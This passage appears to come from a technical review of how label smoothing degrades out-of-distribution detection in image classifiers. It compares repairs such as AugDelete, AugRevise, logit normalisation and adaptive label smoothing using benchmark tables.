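Label smoothing gives the logits a finite target. Training with one-hot labels removes that target, so the logits can grow again. Scaling all logits by the same factor doesn't change the max logit's AUROC, so for it to improve, the new weights must also point in directions that raise ID scores more than OOD scores. The energy score can improve from growth alone, because its $-\log S_{\text{MSP}}$ term matters less as the logits get larger.

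On the v2 ResNet-50, AugDelete raised the max logit's near-OOD AUROC from 69.20% to 78.69% and its far-OOD AUROC from 76.47% to 87.47%. Accuracy fell from 80.92% to 80.31%. These are the averages of near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for seven scores:

| Score | v1 | v2 | v2 after AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.63 | 77.01 | 81.61 |
| Max-logit | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | 81.83 |
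| GEN | 83.31 | 82.46 | 83.10 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | 81.70 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | 77.54 |
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 |

The energy score gains 29 points and is close to the max logit, as it was on the v1 weights. KNN doesn't change, because it uses only the features, which AugDelete doesn't modify. NNGuide, which also depends on the features, recovers only about half of its loss.

The AUROC of the repaired max logit matches v1, but its FPR95 does not. The average FPR95 falls from 84.8% to 63.1%, still ten points worse than v1's 53.0%. The same shortfall appears on other networks. In this table the v2 figure comes before the arrow and the repaired one after it, and the last column gives the v1 network for comparison:

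| Network | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | v1 far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.92 → 80.31 | 69.20 → 78.69 | 76.47 → 87.47 | 83.49 → 56.18 | 38.20 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.22 → 80.92 | 72.06 → 80.27 | 79.28 → 88.64 | 82.66 → 50.59 | 40.64 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.64 → 81.45 | 66.56 → 76.67 | 68.32 → 83.84 | 91.84 → 71.38 | 41.22 |
| RegNet | 82.96 → 82.86 | 72.13 → 76.74 | 78.41 → 87.79 | 91.49 → 66.05 | 45.16 |
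| MobileNetV2 | 72.22 → 70.24 | 73.89 → 75.45 | 80.74 → 83.63 | 62.88 → 56.23 | 38.54 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.59 → 82.98 | 76.44 → 79.41 | 84.58 → 88.88 | 53.83 → 45.69 | – |
| Swin-T | 81.59 → 81.30 | 75.66 → 81.01 | 84.80 → 90.96 | 67.81 → 37.79 | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.14 → 81.00 | 68.30 → 79.83 | 83.54 → 91.87 | 79.23 → 30.31 | – |

AugDelete improves detection on all eight networks. But the five that have a v1 version still accept more far-OOD images after the repair than v1 does under the same threshold rule, and the gap is 30 points for Wide ResNet-50. MobileNetV2 is a poor candidate for the repair because it loses two points of accuracy, falling below its v1 version, and still detects far-OOD images less well than v1. The transformers have the best far-OOD results after the repair, but without plain-trained versions we can't tell how much of the recipe's damage it undid.

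AugDelete needs only part of the training set. For a ResNet and Swin-T, a tenth of the images gave a large improvement, and the gains levelled off at 20% to 30%. Fine-tuning the whole network for 15 epochs, instead of only the last layer, cut ResNet-50's far-OOD FPR95 further, from 56.2% to 45.5%. However, it lowered Swin-T's far-OOD AUROC by 3.5 points and reduced the accuracy of both models.

### What the last layer can't fix

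Fitting a new last layer recovers only part of the detection performance lost to label smoothing, which suggests that smoothing also harms earlier layers. Xiong and colleagues tested this repair, called AugDelete, on ImageNet-200, where a plain network's average max-logit AUROC is 87.0%. AugDelete raised the smoothed network's AUROC from 84.0% to 84.9%, less than a third of the way back to the plain network's. It raised the AUROC of a network trained with mixup and CutMix from 85.1% to 85.8%. The gain was much larger for a network trained with the full v2 recipe for 200 epochs, from 82.0% to 86.4%.

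Xiong and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to damaged features. Smoothing barely affects KNN here, so the damage may be in the length of the feature vectors, which KNN doesn't use. Fifteen epochs may also have been too few to undo the old weights.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the repair raised the smoothed network's max-logit AUROC from 82.1% to 89.9% (near) and from 86.1% to 92.5% (far), better than the plain network's. These figures correct for the swapped rows in the supplement. Applied to a plain network, AugDelete did little on any of the three smaller datasets, as expected if it works by removing the effects of soft labels.

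A small test suggests that AugDelete also works outside torchvision. On timm's A1 ResNet-50, it raised the max logit's average AUROC from 82.4% to 88.1%, well above the 83.0% of torchvision's v1 network. A1 was trained with a one-versus-rest loss, which AugDelete as described would replace with softmax cross-entropy, so the change of loss may account for some of the gain. Xiong and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't report the accuracy.

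### AugRevise: changing the recipe

For networks trained from scratch, Xiong and colleagues propose AugRevise. It drops label smoothing, keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, and uses mixed images beside clean ones, as RegMixup does. It then adds a term that compares the scores of a clean image and a mixture made from it:

$$L = H(y,p) + H(\tilde y,\tilde p) + L_{\text{vs}}$$

$$L_{\text{vs}} = -P_\lambda \log P_v - (1-P_\lambda)\log(1-P_v)$$

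$$P_v = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tilde v_j}}{\sum_j e^{v_j} + \sum_j e^{\tilde v_j}}, \qquad P_\lambda = \frac{m}{1+m}, \qquad m = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$$

Here $v$ and $\tilde v$ are the logits of the clean image and the mixture, and $m$ is the more prominent image's share of the mixture. After this training, AugRevise applies AugDelete to the last layer.

The extra term is smallest when $P_v = P_\lambda$, which happens when the clean image's energy score exceeds the mixture's by $\log(1/m)$. That gap is zero for an unmixed image, 0.29 for a 75–25 mixture and 0.69 for an even one. Xiong and colleagues instead describe the target as a ratio of $1/m$ between the two max logits. If a clean image scores 12, a ratio of 2 would put an even mixture at 6, but the formula puts it at about 11.3 and penalises any larger gap.

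A gap of 0.69 can still be useful. Cross-entropy ignores any constant added to all the logits, so under RegMixup a mixture's max logit can be as large as a clean photograph's. The extra term prevents this. In the reported measurements, it made mixtures easier to separate from ID images and harder to separate from OOD images than RegMixup did.

The extra term also makes the mixing strength matter much less. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup's average AUROC fell by more than five points at lighter strengths. With the extra term, it was 87.3%, 87.5% and 87.7% at strengths of 0.2, 1 and 10.

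These are the results for the complete method, with near-OOD AUROC before the slash and far-OOD after it:

| ID dataset | Recipe | Accuracy | Max-logit | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.06 | 87.52 / 91.10 | 90.64 / 92.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | AugRevise | 96.73 | 92.78 / 95.28 | 93.69 / 96.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 77.26 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 80.18 / 82.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | AugRevise | 82.10 | 84.05 / 83.33 | 81.88 / 85.88 |
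| ImageNet-200 | Plain | 86.37 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 81.59 / 91.49 |
| ImageNet-200 | AugRevise | 87.67 | 84.07 / 91.70 | 81.34 / 92.65 |
| ImageNet-1K | Plain (v1) | 76.18 | 76.46 / 89.58 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ImageNet-1K | AugRevise | 77.70 | 79.23 / 90.30 | 72.60 / 92.52 |

AugRevise improves accuracy and max-logit detection on every dataset, and it improves KNN detection in seven of eight comparisons. On CIFAR-10, however, TrivialAugment alone comes within a point of AugRevise's max-logit results, so the rest of the method improves accuracy there but barely improves detection. Adding label smoothing to AugRevise on ImageNet-200 lowered its average AUROC by 0.7 points.

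On ImageNet-1K, AugRevise raises the average max-logit AUROC from v1's 83.02% to 84.77%, but its accuracy is 77.70%, more than three points below v2. AugRevise trained for 100 epochs and v2 for 600, which probably explains much of that gap. When both recipes ran for 200 epochs on ImageNet-200, AugRevise was as accurate as v2 (88.14% against 88.08%) and its average AUROC was six points higher. The paper includes no 600-epoch run of AugRevise on ImageNet-1K, which is the comparison an engineer would most want.

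Fine-tuning with AugRevise is an option between the two methods that takes less compute than full retraining. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the v2 ResNet-50 this way for ten epochs and got AUROCs of 79.3% (near) and 89.9% (far) at an accuracy of 79.86%. The AUROCs are within half a point of those from full retraining, and accuracy is two points higher. Compared with AugDelete, fine-tuning has a lower far-OOD FPR95 (41.9% against 56.2%) but is about half a point less accurate. The paper describes fine-tuning as worse than retraining, which is clear in FPR95 but barely visible in AUROC.

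AugRevise's claimed advantage over other training methods depends on the detection score. T2FNorm, which normalises the features during training, has a higher average AUROC than AugRevise with the max logit on CIFAR-10 (94.9% against 94.0%) and on ImageNet-200 (88.3% against 87.9%). AugRevise matches T2FNorm on CIFAR-10 with KNN and beats it on ImageNet-200 with NNGuide, but a method is more likely to come out ahead when it can be tried with several scores. All the results for AugDelete and AugRevise come from the group that developed them.

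### Normalising the logits after training

An engineer without access to the training data can still change how the score uses the logits. Cattelan (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, looked for better confidence scores for failure prediction and found that a simple normalisation of the logits works well on many pretrained classifiers. The score is

$$S_{\text{norm}}(x) = \max_j \frac{v_j - \bar v}{\lVert v - \bar v\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert u \rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_j |u_j|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

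where $\bar v$ is the average logit. LogitNorm also divides the logits by their length, but it does so in the training loss. This normalisation leaves the network's weights and predictions alone.

Xia and colleagues applied it to networks trained with label smoothing. They tried integer values of $p$ from 1 to 8 on held-out labelled images (10,000 for ImageNet) and kept the one with the lowest error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. They chose $p = 5$ for a ResNet-50 trained with $\alpha = 0.2$.

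Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and gives two images an MSP of about 0.70. Image A has one logit of 7.75 and the rest at zero. Image B has logits of 9 and 7.8 and the rest at zero. With $p = 5$, A's normalised score is 1.00 and B's is 0.92, because B's second logit adds to the denominator. The image with the higher max logit therefore gets the lower score. This helps failure prediction in a smoothed network, where wrong predictions tend to have higher max logits than right ones at the same MSP.

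Xia and colleagues also prove that adding a positive constant to a set of positive logits lowers the normalised score while leaving the softmax unchanged. The proof doesn't cover the score as they use it, because they subtract the average logit, which cancels the constant. Their more relevant argument is that a few large logits dominate both the softmax and the $p$-norm, and raising only those lowers the normalised score while barely changing the MSP.

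In their tests, normalisation brought smoothed networks close to networks trained on one-hot labels at failure prediction. This held for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and a network that labels the pixels of street scenes. It made little difference to the networks trained on one-hot labels, whose max logits provide little information about errors beyond the MSP. Cattelan likewise found that the method doesn't help every classifier, and recommends using the MSP for those it doesn't help.

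Xia and colleagues tested normalisation on failure prediction, not on unfamiliar classes, so the benefit may not carry over. On the v1 ResNet-50, the max logit detects unfamiliar images better than the MSP, which suggests that ID images tend to have larger max logits than OOD images at the same MSP. Normalisation would then lower the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, making detection worse. On the v2 weights, the max logit is worse than the MSP, so normalisation is more likely to help there. Testing this would require only the logits of the two published networks.

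### Adaptive label smoothing

Setting the smoothing strength below zero might reverse its effect on the logits, but Xia and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable. With $\alpha = -0.1$ and ten classes, the correct class gets a target of 1.09 and every other class gets −0.01. No softmax output can match these targets, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the logits grow.

Adaptive label smoothing separates the two things that ordinary smoothing does. Xu and colleagues argue that pushing the incorrect classes towards equal probabilities helps classification, while the fixed target for the correct class harms detection. Their loss keeps only the equalising part:

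$$L = H(y,p) + \beta \sqrt{\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne k}(p_j - \bar p)^2}$$

$k$ is the predicted class, $\bar p$ is the average probability of the other classes and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the standard deviation of the other classes' probabilities. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.071, so with $\beta = 5$ the penalty adds 0.35 to a cross-entropy of 0.36. For 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it adds nothing. The penalty also approaches zero as the predicted class's probability approaches 1, so it does not limit the gap between the logits to a finite value.

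The penalty assumes that the predicted class is correct, so Xu and colleagues apply it only to training images that the network already classifies correctly. Applying it to every image with a strength of 100 made training fail. They tested the method in the same experiments that showed label smoothing harming the max logit. These are false positive rates averaged over five tests, and lower is better:

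| Score | Plain | Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Adaptive, $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 38.8 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| Entropy | 37.7 | 38.0 | 35.2 |
| Max-logit | 30.0 | 38.7 | 29.3 |
| Energy | 29.8 | 38.6 | 29.4 |
| GradNorm | 43.5 | 38.5 | 39.9 |

Adaptive smoothing avoids almost all of the harm that ordinary smoothing does to the max logit and energy scores. Its average accuracy is 95.03%, compared with 95.00% for ordinary smoothing and 94.83% for plain training. Compared with plain training, it improves the MSP by almost three points but the max logit by less than one, and it makes the max logit worse on the MNIST and CIFAR-100 tests. No single smoothing strength suits both scores, since at $\beta = 20$ the MSP improves further, to 34.0%, but the max logit, at 32.4%, is worse than with plain training.

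In another test, on photographs of diseased rice leaves, a ResNet-50 reached a max-logit AUROC of 91.4% with plain training, 80.6% with ordinary smoothing and 92.2% with adaptive smoothing. Only Xu and colleagues have reported these results, and they compared smoothing strengths on the same unfamiliar classes they used to report performance, which slightly favours their method. *SmoothOperator* (2026) addresses the same problem with a modulated form of label smoothing for classifiers whose classes closely resemble one another.

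### Choosing between the repairs

The repairs differ most in what they require of someone who already has a trained network:

| Repair | What must change | Training needed | OOD scores that improve | Source of the OOD results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugDelete | Last layer | 15 epochs on stored features from part of the training set | Logit scores, not KNN | Xiong and colleagues only |
| AugRevise, fine-tuned | Whole network | 10 epochs | Max-logit | Xiong and colleagues only |
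| AugRevise, from scratch | Whole network | 100 epochs on clean and mixed images | Logit scores and mostly KNN | Xiong and colleagues only |
| Logit normalisation | The score | None, but labelled ID images to choose $p$ | Not tested | None; two groups support it for failure prediction |
| Adaptive label smoothing | Whole network | 200 or 600 epochs | Mostly MSP and entropy | Xu and colleagues only |

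Switching to a different score may make a repair unnecessary. On the unrepaired v2 ResNet-50, GEN averages 82.5% AUROC, compared with 83.1% for the max logit after AugDelete, and the network keeps its full accuracy. On RegNet, GEN reaches 84.2% without repair, while the max logit reaches 82.3% after repair. AugDelete is more useful to an engineer who has to keep a score that depends on the size of the logits, either because an existing system uses that score or because it works best on the inputs that matter.
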